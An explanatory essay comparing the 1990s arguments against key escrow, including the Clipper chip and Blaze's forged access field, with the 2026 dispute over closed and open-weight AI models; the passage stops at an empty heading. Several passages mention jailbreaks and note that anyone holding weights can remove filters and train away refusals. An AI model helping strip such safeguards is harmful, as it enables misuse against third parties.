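# Closed AI Models as Concentrated Targets: What the Case Against Key Escrow Shows

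## What are key escrow and closed AI models?

Key escrow is the practice of storing a copy of a decryption key, or the means to recover it, with a third party, so that someone other than the user can read the user's encrypted data. A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and lets others use the model only through a service. Both involve a custodian, a party that holds a copy of a secret, whether a key or a set of weights.

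The US government promoted key escrow in the 1990s, most famously through the Clipper chip, an encryption device. Security researchers argued then, and again in 2015, that stores of keys would become targets and that their loss would harm everyone. In July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, critics made a similar argument against closed models. Whether that argument is fair depends on what key escrow agents and closed-model companies each hold.

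### Encryption, keys and escrow

Suppose a woman photographs a letter from her hospital and sends the picture to her brother by phone. The picture crosses a wireless network, several companies' cables and the messaging service's servers, and a person with access to any of these could copy it. Encryption guards against this by scrambling the picture before it leaves her phone. Recovering the original, which cryptographers call the plaintext, requires the right key, a long secret number that the unscrambling procedure needs as an input. The procedure is usually public, and it works equally well for anyone who has the key, including a thief who has copied it from the brother.

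Many messaging services limit what such a thief can gain by having the two phones agree on a temporary key and delete it after use, so a later theft does not expose earlier messages. Engineers call this forward secrecy, and Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, count it among the practices that escrow would reverse.

An escrow agent is a company or public office that can recover the key. In the simplest design, the agent stores a copy of the key. In another, the sender's phone encrypts the temporary key a second time, using a key that the agent knows, and attaches the result to the message. The agent then has much less to store, but anyone who obtains its one key can open every message prepared this way. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) describes both designs, along with a variant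 that splits the ability to recover a key among several agents. It calls all of these "key recovery" because each involves a very sensitive secret that somebody must protect for a long time.

A police officer with a court order can then go to the agent and read the hospital letter without the woman or her brother ever knowing. This is called exceptional access, a built-in way for an authority to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. The term was once used more broadly. *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, part of a 1996 National Academies study of cryptography policy, also applied it to an employer opening an employee's encrypted files and to a user who has lost a key and wants the spare. The last case shows that escrow can be useful. If the brother keeps his family's medical records in an encrypted archive and forgets the password, he can recover them only with a spare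 key, perhaps one kept in a bank deposit box. The dispute has always been about spare keys that governments can use without telling the owner.

Some services need no escrow agent because the company that runs them already holds the keys, so the police can take a court order straight to that company. In other services only the users hold the keys, and the company has nothing useful to hand over. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) attributes the renewed demand for government access largely to the spread of this second kind of service.

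### Weights, and what it takes to run a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 2 and 5 over connections with weights 0.3 and −0.1 computes 0.3 × 2 + (−0.1) × 5 = 0.1, applies a simple fixed rule to the result and passes the output to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights, and its ability to draft a contract or find a bug in a program depends on their combined values.

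The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm sets these values during training by running the model on an immense number of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

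Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. A computer loads the weights into its chips' memory, converts the user's text into numbers and works through the model's layers to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can do this without the developer's permission or a connection to the developer's servers.

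But a commercial service contains more than weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (GPT-5, say) from the system built around it (ChatGPT), which adds a chat window, web access and software that screens inputs and outputs. Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use, exist in both. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the weights themselves, while filters and account checks are separate software on the company's machines. A user who wants forbidden help from a closed model has to get past all of these from the outside, typically with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

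A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, but access to the model varies. A few closed models are off limits to everyone outside the company. Others are available through an app or an interface that customers' own programs can send requests to, and some developers let customers adjust a model for their own purposes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Its developer may still withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" and "open source" don't mean quite the same thing.

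Opening a model's weights gives the people who download them control over how the model is used. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' details to anyone, but a criminal can also run the same model with its safeguards removed. A website can take down its download page, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw all the copies that people have already made.

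### The four things a provider holds

A provider is a company that runs a closed model as a service. For simplicity, we assume the provider also developed the model. It therefore holds the weights, its users' conversations, and the power to change the model's behavior or switch it off.

The weights are the most expensive of these to produce. Someone who steals them can run the model in private without its safeguards, and the provider cannot recover the copy. The thief might be an outside attacker or an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Accidental loss is a smaller worry because a provider can keep backups, though every backup is another copy to guard. A developer can also obtain part of the weights' value without access to them through distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. The resulting imitation may be a good one.

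Conversations reach the provider because the model runs on the provider's computers. Those computers ordinarily need the user's text in readable form to produce an answer, so a closed model cannot simply copy the design of messaging services in which only users hold the keys. If a thief takes stored conversations or an insider browses them, users' medical worries, business plans and unpublished work are permanently exposed. If the provider loses the conversations without exposing them, it does much less harm, mostly to users who wanted their old chats back.

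A provider can change a closed model's behaviour by retraining it, altering a filter or rewriting the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the service places before the user's text. One change can reach every user, so an intruder or insider who abuses this power could make the model give slanted answers or drop a safeguard for all of them. If the provider loses this power, it cannot fix known faults. Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem, because they can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone install it.

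Finally, the provider can close an account, cut off a region or withdraw the model. If it uses this power wrongly, blameless people lose a working tool. If an attack, a bankruptcy or a technical fault takes the provider down, the products that other companies have built on its model may fail too. The provider is then a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. If other people hold copies of the weights, the provider cannot shut those copies down, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

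### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists have long classified these mishaps by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that a secret stays secret, integrity means that nobody improperly alters the system or its data, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its rules for federal agencies on these three properties. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), each agency judges separately for each property whether a failure would do low, moderate or high damage.

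The answers can vary widely. In NIST's worked examples, a public website holds nothing confidential, but tampering or an outage would do moderate damage. A police force's investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Sensor readings at a power plant need no secrecy, but they rate high for integrity and availability because a false or missing reading could be disastrous.

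A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them on each count. The power plant's control system also contains routine office records, which rate low throughout, so the system starts at low for confidentiality and high for the rest. Similarly, NIST requires an agency to protect passwords and encryption keys as carefully as the most sensitive user information in the system. By this reasoning, an escrow agent with keys to a whole country's messages would have to guard those keys as carefully as the most sensitive message. An AI provider that stores everyone's conversations together is in much the same position.

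Key escrow mainly endangers confidentiality. A thief who copies the escrow agent's key can read the hospital letter, but if a fire destroys the agent's records, the woman and her brother can still message each other because their phones have the keys they need. Integrity can also suffer, since some systems use one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it, and a thief with that key can forge messages. A closed model is exposed in more ways. Theft of weights or conversations is a loss of confidentiality, tampering with the model is a loss of integrity, and an outage is a loss of availability that users feel at once because they have no copy of their own.

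Open weights change each of these answers. Published weights, like the public website, contain no secret to steal. Availability improves for anyone with suitable hardware, because a copy on their own computer keeps working if the developer goes out of business. Users become responsible for integrity, which includes checking that a downloaded copy is genuine and installing corrections.

Misuse of a model fits none of the three headings. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) adds a separate category for generative models, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. A successful jailbreak need not reveal anyone's secrets, corrupt anyone's data or interrupt anyone's service. It may harm strangers who have never used the model, such as the targets of a cyberattack that the model helped to plan. Encryption poses a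 loosely similar danger because it can stop the police from reading a criminal's messages, which was the reason governments gave for wanting escrow.

A company that keeps its model closed can look for such misuse, correct the model for everyone and, if necessary, withdraw it. It can do so only because it holds all four things, which also gives others a reason to rob, infiltrate or coerce it. Does keeping these four things in a few companies concentrate risk or make it manageable?

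## Why did security experts reject escrowed encryption keys?

The security experts who opposed key escrow accepted that police sometimes have good reason to read a suspect's messages, but they did not know how anyone could run an escrow system safely. An escrow agent would have to keep its keys secret for years while using them at short notice for thousands of police forces. The argument grew out of the dispute over the Clipper chip. In 1994 a researcher found that Clipper's users could trick the chip and escape the wiretap. The discovery made the front page of the *New York Times* and is easy to confuse with the argument against storing keys, which is about theft and abuse rather than evasion by users.

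### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993 and adopted its design as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. The chip was first used in a box that AT&T sold for more than $1,000. The box plugged in between a telephone and its handset, and pressing a button during a call scrambled the conversation if the other person had a box too. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T had planned to sell the box with ordinary encryption. The government worried that criminals would use it, so it persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the boxes.

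The chip encrypted speech with Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. Skipjack used 80-bit keys. The usual civilian cipher of the time used 56-bit keys, so trying every possible key would have taken about 17 million times as many attempts against Skipjack.

Clipper used three kinds of key. The two boxes agreed on a new session key for each call and used it to scramble the speech. Each chip had its own permanent unit key, which it used only to encrypt a copy of the session key. All the chips shared one family key.

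At the start of a call, each chip prepared a Law Enforcement Access Field, a package of data for any police wiretapper. It first encrypted the 80-bit session key with its unit key. It then added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering. Finally, it encrypted all 128 bits with the family key and sent them ahead of the conversation. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a correct checksum.

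A police officer with a wiretap order would record the field along with the scrambled call. A decryption machine containing the family key would remove the field's outer layer of encryption and reveal the chip's serial number. The officer then needed that chip's unit key. NIST held one component of each unit key, and the Treasury Department held the other.

The two components combine through exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose a unit key had only four bits, 1011. The people programming the chip draw a random component for NIST, say 0110, and give the Treasury the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1101. When the police bring the components together, the exclusive-or of 0110 and 1101 gives back 1011. A thief who steals only NIST's component learns nothing about the key, because the missing component could be any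 of the sixteen four-bit strings, and each would produce a different key. The real key and its two components each had 80 bits.

With the unit key, the machine could recover the session key and use it to decrypt the call. The unit key never changed, so the machine could also decrypt every other call that the chip had encrypted. The rules therefore required officers to erase the key when the wiretap order expired.

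*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes the precautions taken to protect the escrowed keys. Smid managed the escrow program at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed it as an outside expert. Representatives of both escrow agencies had to be present whenever a technician programmed a batch of chips. They took the key components away on floppy disks, in encrypted form, and locked them in safes. When police needed a key, the escrow officers would carry the disks to the decryption machine and load them. The officers could not use the machine to listen to calls, and nobody needed to see a key. Denning and Smid wrote that the aim was to make the risk of unauthorized access negligible, but they did not assess how well the safeguards would achieve it.

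### How users could escape the wiretap

The NSA lent Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a prototype card that added Clipper's functions to a personal computer. He wanted to know whether people could use the strong cipher while sending the police a useless access field, and *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that very little stopped them.

The receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the encrypted session key in the field is genuine. It can test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. The sender's own card would test any string on request, so a program could feed it random strings until one passed, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze calculated that at 38 milliseconds per attempt, a search would last about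 42 minutes. With sixty cards working at once, it would take less than 45 seconds.

The sender then replaces the real field with the string that worked, and the recipient's unmodified card accepts it. Investigators who decrypt the string find a random serial number and 80 random bits where the session key should be. Blaze built a file-encryption program that worked this way. The 42-minute delay makes the method impractical for phone calls but not for email. Two people who both wanted to avoid the government could more easily have their software leave out the field and have the receiving card generate its own.

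A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the average search on one card to more than five years. But the field had no spare room. The designers would have had to either enlarge it and rework much of the equipment, or leave out part of the session key and let investigators guess the rest.

NIST replied for the government in June 1994, after seeing a draft of Blaze's paper. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said the designers had known that users could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble, and had accepted this. NIST argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it simpler to buy a different device or encrypt the message a second time. That was true, but it also gave critics more reason to ask, as they had from the start, why criminals would use Clipper at all. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone box gave users no way to test strings,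 and that production cards could lock up after too many bad ones. Blaze had considered such a lock and pointed out that a vandal could then disable someone's card by sending it noise.

Both sides agreed that the attack exposed nobody's conversations. A forged field helps its sender evade the police, but it does not help anyone read an honest user's calls or take a disk from NIST's safe. Blaze observed that forgery made the sender's messages safer, if anything, because a thief with the escrowed keys could not open them either. His paper showed that escrow might fail to deliver what the police wanted, not that stored keys would be stolen.

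### Why a store of keys is hard to protect

Abelson and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the argument about theft in May 1997. By then the government had moved on from Clipper to plans in which private companies would hold the keys, so the group examined what any such system would have to do, whoever ran it. The eleven authors included Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. In 2015, after the FBI director and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted messages, most of them wrote *Keys under doormats* with several new colleagues.

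Security experts objected mainly that an escrowed key had to be both closely guarded and quickly available to police, and that these demands conflict. The usual way to protect a valuable secret is to use it seldom, keep it on a machine with no network connection and divide it among several people who must all take part to use it. US rules of the time gave recovery agents two hours to answer a government request, day or night, and a British plan allowed one hour. In that time the agent had to confirm that the request came from a real officer at one of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, check the court order, recover the right key, send it securely and record the transaction. A clerk with doubts about the paperwork might have no time to resolve them. A criminal who stole an officer's digital signature might get a key by sending a convincing request, without having to break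 into the system that stored it.

The damage from a theft depends on how the escrow system is designed. Abelson and colleagues counted a single key for all messages among the worst designs. Separate keys for each user, as in Clipper, limit the harm from losing any one of them. But the escrow agent has to create and protect millions of keys, and a thief who copies the database still gets them all. Messages also have to carry a label showing which agent can open them, so attackers can see which agent to target.

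In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or store them offline. Clipper's history supports a weaker claim, that rapid access did not rule out splitting keys but would have moved the components from safes to networked computers. Clipper's designers split every key and still aimed to give police access within two hours, but they planned to reach that speed by replacing the floppy disks with workstations that would send the components electronically. Someone also has to put the components together, and a thief can attack the machine where that happens. The 1997 group added that splitting a key in two at least doubles the agents' costs.

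Escrow also makes a theft worse by removing forward secrecy. Suppose a foreign intelligence service records a company's encrypted messages for five years without being able to read them, then breaks into the company's network. With forward secrecy, the spies can read only messages sent between the break-in and its discovery. With escrow, the escrow agent must keep a way to decrypt old messages because the police may ask for them later. Spies who steal the agent's key can then read all five years of messages at once, and issuing a new key would not undo the loss.

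The further back investigators want to read, the more messages a breach could expose. If they want to look back over one year, one year of everyone's messages is at risk. By 2015, many companies were adopting forward secrecy because they had concluded that every network is eventually breached.

Experts also objected that key escrow would be too complex to build securely. The 1997 group estimated that a worldwide system would soon have to connect thousands of products and escrow agents with tens of thousands of police agencies and about 100 million internet users. They cited Clipper's flaws, including those that Blaze had found, as evidence that even the NSA, perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organization in the world, could not get a much smaller system right the first time. To show that encryption is difficult even without escrow, the 2015 group gave the example of Heartbleed, an elementary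 programming error that sat for two years in software used by about two-thirds of websites and left 17% of all sites open to data theft. They also noted that some newly discovered weaknesses came from ciphers that programmers had deliberately weakened in the 1990s to satisfy US export rules, and that websites still accepted twenty years later.

Secrecy makes such faults harder to find. Customers complain when a bank's website fails, but an access feature is supposed to work without the user noticing. Users therefore cannot tell lawful use from abuse, and engineers have fewer chances to see how the feature behaves in practice. When an office employee asks for a spare key, by contrast, everyone involved knows that someone has used it. Abelson and colleagues thought that a covert system lost its first line of defense because the key's owner could not watch for misuse.

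The 2015 group suspected that jurisdiction would be the hardest problem. A British company whose messaging app has users in China might have to give Chinese police access, and German companies might not buy a product that the US government could open. If each country insists on its own copy of the keys, attackers have more places to steal them from and more officials to bribe. If only one country has them, others may ban the product or build their own, and criminals can buy software from a country that takes no part.

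Abelson and colleagues reissued their report in 1998 and wrote that its main finding remained "substantively unchallenged", but it was still largely a prediction. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full Clipper product. No country has run an escrow system on the scale the report discusses, so the evidence has to come from similar systems.

### What break-ins at similar systems show

The closest example of an abused access feature comes from Greece, where someone listened to the mobile phones of about a hundred senior officials for ten months in 2004 and 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the targets included the prime minister, his defense and foreign ministers, activists and journalists. The intruders had planted hidden software in four of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Spinellis, who co-wrote the magazine's account, explains that the software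 exploited the exchanges' "lawful interception" capability, which lets a phone company carry out wiretap orders.

Vodafone Greece had never bought this feature. Ericsson, the manufacturer, had added it in a 2003 software upgrade, and because Vodafone had not ordered it, Vodafone also lacked the tools to audit its use. Vodafone discovered the intrusion only when some text messages went astray, and by 2015 investigators still had not identified the culprits. Built-in access was clearly to blame, since the intruders used a function designed for the police, although no central store of keys was involved. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules, it also found security problems in every one submitted for testing.

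The danger can come from staff as well as from intruders. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people, among them judges, politicians and business leaders. Abelson and colleagues thought the motive was money, possibly including blackmail. The insiders also abused access built for the police, and stronger defenses against outsiders would not have stopped them.

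Google's case is less clear, because it supports the claim that surveillance records attract spies but is weak evidence about escrow itself. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reported that Chinese hackers who had broken into the company's servers some years earlier reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets. It contained details of court orders, some of which could have shown China which of its agents the Americans were watching. The officials who described the breach did not know how much the hackers had learned. Google could already read the email on its servers, so nobody had forced it to weaken its encryption or store extra keys. It held a sensitive list because of court orders, and it kept that list in one place.

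In November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A 1994 law requires US carriers to build wiretapping into their networks, and that requirement contributed to the last of these losses. But the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and carriers keep call records for their own purposes regardless of wiretapping.

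The closest precedent for the theft of an escrow database involved no government access. The security company RSA made small devices that generate login codes, each from its own secret starting value, called a seed. In 2011 intruders stole seeds from the company, which weakened a product that other organizations relied on for security. The 2015 group considered this theft far more serious than the better-known attack on Sony in 2014. Like an escrow agent, RSA held secrets that its customers' security depended on. Central storage was to blame, so the case is also relevant to closed AI models, which no access mandate created.

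The Microsoft theft of 2023 was similar. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported the following year that hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The board could not establish how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft's systems used it to sign login tokens, which tell a server that a user has already logged in, so the hackers could forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second fault let it open government ones as well. Microsoft had made a great deal depend on this one key for its own convenience, not because an access law required it.

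### If companies can guard signing keys, why not escrow keys?

The Microsoft theft bears on the best reply to the critics, that technology companies already protect secrets as dangerous as an escrow key. A phone maker signs each software update with a secret key, and its phones install only updates with a valid signature. Someone who stole that key and found a way to deliver a false update could take over the phones and read everything on them. If society trusts a phone maker with this key, it is not obvious why the company could not guard a decryption key in the same vault.

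The usual answer is that a company seldom needs its software-signing key, whereas an escrow key would be in use whenever the police had a case. A company may publish an update every few weeks, on its own schedule, so it can keep the signing key offline, require several trusted employees to be present, and take its time examining each update before signing it. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that an agent holding an escrow key exposes it to compromise or misuse each time the agent recovers something for an investigator. Escrow requests would also come from outsiders whose identity the company had to verify, while updates come from its own engineers.

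Stolen signing keys and stolen escrow keys also do different harm. A thief with a signing key has to get a false update onto the victim's phone, which leaves evidence, and the company can replace the key once it discovers the theft. An escrow key lets a thief decrypt recordings made years ago without leaving a trace on anyone's device. Abelson and colleagues drew a similar contrast with certification authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites and other users of encryption. A thief who steals an authority's key can forge certificates, but the key does not directly reveal any user's secrets.

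These differences are real, but they are a matter of degree. Thieves do sometimes obtain signing keys. The 2015 group noted that Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was signed with keys that belonged to legitimate companies. Automated systems used the Microsoft key to sign logins, so its frequency of use was closer to an escrow key's than to that of a key that signs an occasional update. But nobody can say that frequent use led to the theft without knowing how the hackers got the key. The answer also depends on what the police ask for. If they needed only a few dozen decryptions a year and could wait a week for each, a company could handle the escrow key much as it handles its signing key.

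Many employers keep spare keys to their staff's laptops, and the 2015 group agreed that this small-scale escrow works tolerably well. The people involved often know one another, nobody needs to hide the data recovery from the user, and one company's loss does not expose the rest of the country. These advantages disappear when the system has to give every police force secret access to every user's data.

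### Proposals that tried to meet the objections

The first revision, in July 1996, proposed that "trusted private sector parties" hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and that users could go to them to recover lost keys. The administration hoped this would calm fears of government abuse. That October, it offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on the idea, and membership later passed fifty. But a store of keys would still exist, even if companies held it instead of the government.

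The 1997 report was probably not the main reason the government gave up on key escrow. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and the privacy movement, and most of them said the main reason was industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Companies led by Microsoft argued that nobody abroad would buy products that the US government could decrypt, and the European Commission's rejection of escrow in late 1997 made that hard to dispute. One former NSA official instead credited court rulings against export controls and wider public anger over privacy. Eleven interviews, some with former officials who could not speak freely, are weak evidence, but the majority's account fits the timing, since the government kept pursuing escrow for three years after Blaze's paper.

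Jarvis and Martin also note that officials could accept the engineers' account of the risk and still think the risk worth taking. That judgment depends on how badly the police need access. In 2011, Blaze pointed out that US investigators had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. A decade later, Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer during the Clipper years, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency's warnings were only beginning to come true, as unbreakable encryption reached the mass market.

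Later proposals have tried to shrink the target. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a scheme for locked phones that relied on the comparison with signing keys. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police with a warrant would read this from a seized phone and send it to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in its vault. Unlocking the phone this way would also permanently freeze its contents, so police could not plant evidence and the owner would know it had been unlocked.

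Someone who stole the manufacturer's key would still need physical access to each phone, so they could not read a whole country's messages remotely. This answers much of the 1997 argument, but it does not address the volume of requests, because one company would have to serve police forces around the world. When the 2015 group considered a similar arrangement, they asked how a manufacturer could reliably identify thousands of agencies or ensure that each had obtained the phone lawfully. They also warned that the manufacturer would have to protect its decryption keys for as long as people used the phones.

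British officials have proposed a method of access that needs no stored keys. As Jarvis and Martin describe it, a messaging company would "silently add" a government user to an encrypted chat when the police required it. The participants' phones would then encrypt each new message for that user too. The government could not read earlier messages, so this design gives up much less forward secrecy than escrow does. But the company would need the power to hide a participant from the others, and an intruder or a dishonest employee who gained that power could join any conversation.

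Client-side scanning would leave the encryption alone. To find images of child sexual abuse, software on the phone would calculate a short fingerprint of each picture, compare it with a central library of fingerprints from known images and report any match to the police. There would be no key to steal, but anyone who could add fingerprints to the library could make every phone search for something else, such as a banned political cartoon. Civil rights groups protested against both this idea and the silent user, technology companies objected that both proposals would create new vulnerabilities, and neither succeeded.

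## Does the case against escrowed keys apply to closed AI models?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter from a group of technology companies dated July 24, urges US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The letter doesn't mention escrow, and most of it is about competition and cost, but one paragraph makes a security argument much like the one against key escrow. It argues that attackers can breach a closed model, people can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few such models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

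They did concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to a closed model called Claude, pressed the same point in a reply three days later. He wrote that nobody can withdraw released weights, and that it is very difficult to put safeguards on them or monitor how people use them. He still called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and instead of a ban he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

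Both sides had money at stake. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the letter, including chip makers, cloud companies and services that charge to run open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia gains from any new model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. Cheap open models could reduce their margins. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. The research group Epoch AI also lists open-weight models from both, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments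 carefully, but they don't show that either argument is wrong.

Nvidia had already used the escrow precedent in a dispute over chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives in 2025 over suspected tracking features, while some American legislators wanted chips to have tracking or disabling features. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* replied to both. It cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access creates "centralized vulnerabilities", and argued that a remote off switch would create them too.

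A kill switch resembles escrow because the chip works without one, and anyone who stole the secret that operates it might disable machines in hospitals and data centers around the world. (The company's history was less careful. It said Clipper's flaws let malicious parties tamper with the system, but the flaw Blaze found mainly let users escape the wiretap.) The argument doesn't transfer directly to closed models, though. A provider can switch its model off because the model runs on the provider's own computers, without adding a hidden control to something the customer bought.

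### How weights resemble escrowed keys

The security experts' case against escrow started from the premise that escrowed keys were very valuable secrets that had to be available at all times. Model weights fit that description, if anything, better than the keys do. Clipper's officials could lock their disks in a safe between court orders, but people use a popular model around the clock, so its provider cannot take the weights offline without shutting down the service.

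Replacing a stolen model does not undo the theft, because the thief still has the old one, just as replacing a stolen key does not protect messages that spies have already recorded.

However, the two thefts hurt different people. A stolen escrow key exposes everyone whose messages it opens. The theft of model weights hurts the provider, which loses exclusive use of an expensive asset, and may hurt strangers whom the thief attacks with the model's help, but the weights do not by themselves open users' stored conversations. A provider therefore has a stronger reason to guard its weights than an escrow agent has to guard other people's keys. It may still spend too little on security, because it does not bear the harm to strangers. Users' conversations resemble an escrow database more closely than the weights do, since they are other people's secrets and a leak may hurt the provider much less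 than its users.

### What happens when the custodian goes away?

The comparison no longer holds once someone proposes removing the target. The woman who photographed her hospital letter can send it to her brother without an escrow agent. The government adds the agent for its own purposes, so critics could recommend leaving it out. The police would lose the access that escrow gives them, but nobody's messages would become less secure.

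A closed model's provider creates the weights and is their first custodian. Nobody else can run the model until the provider gives them a copy. The nearest equivalent to dropping escrow would be not to train the model at all, which neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei proposed.

The signatories wanted developers to be free to publish weights. Publishing does remove the target, because nobody needs to break into a company to get a file that is on a public website. But it does so by giving the secret away, whereas encryption in which only the users' own devices hold the keys removes the central store and keeps the messages secret. The equivalent in messaging would be to publish everyone's keys, which would end key theft but let anyone read the messages.

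The worry that attackers can breach closed models is therefore a poor reason to open them. A breach gives the weights to someone who was not supposed to have them, and an open release gives them to every such person at once. Publishing dangerous weights would make the problem worse, and if the weights are harmless, their theft is mainly a financial loss for the provider.

The letter's other complaints do not depend on theft, and they are stronger. Outsiders can examine published weights far more closely than a closed service, and customers who have their own copy do not depend on one company to keep it running. Amodei accepted that open weights give customers more control but doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

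### Why more custodians mean less secrecy but fewer outages

A "single point of failure" usually means a part whose failure would make a system unavailable, and the standard remedy is to add duplicates of that part. But duplicating a secret makes it harder to keep.

Suppose five companies each hold a full copy of the same weights, and each has an independent 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. The probability that all five keep their copies safe is 0.95^5, or about 77.4%. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is therefore about 22.6%, compared with 5% if only one company held the weights.

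Suppose instead that each company has a 5% chance of going out of business during the year. Customers lose the model altogether only if all five fail, and the chance of that is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. If n independent custodians each fail with probability q, the chance of losing secrecy is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which rises as n grows, while the chance of losing availability is q^n, which falls as n grows.

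Real companies are not independent, because they use the same software and often the same suppliers, so one fault can affect several of them. If all five always failed together, both probabilities would be 5%. The arithmetic therefore slightly overstates the risk to secrecy and greatly understates the risk of outages.

Splitting a secret, as Clipper's designers did, makes it harder to steal but easier to lose by accident. If two agencies each hold one component, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing it to a thief, the chance that both are stolen is 0.25%. But if each agency has a 5% chance of accidentally destroying its component, the police have a 9.75% chance of losing access, because they need both. Two AI companies could in principle divide a model's weights between them similarly, but they would have to cooperate to produce every part of every answer, which would probably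 be slow and expensive.

The rule helps to explain why the case against escrow was so one-sided. An escrow agent gives thieves another place to look and does almost nothing for availability, because the two phones already have the keys they need. It helps only an owner who has lost a key. A provider that lets three cloud companies host its AI model also gives thieves three more places to try, but its customers get some protection against an outage.

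Once a model's weights are openly released, they are no longer secret, and no company's failure can take the model away from someone who has a copy and a machine to run it on. The machine is often harder to get than the copy. *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, a post by sarahbmyers, argues that publishing weights does little on its own to shift power, because a few technology giants still own most of the computing infrastructure. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented computers can lose access to it in the same cloud outage that takes down a closed model, although it can then move its copy somewhere else.

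Competition among closed providers involves the same tradeoff. If five companies have different models of roughly equal ability, a customer whose provider fails can switch to another. But a thief who wants a model that is good at finding software flaws needs to steal from only one of the five. Competition could therefore give the letter's signatories part of what they wanted, fewer single points of failure, without open weights, but it would still make models with that ability harder to keep secret.

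Tampering falls somewhere in between. Having more custodians makes it more likely that someone will corrupt a copy of the model, but fewer people use each copy.

### When is the risk of theft a reason to publish?

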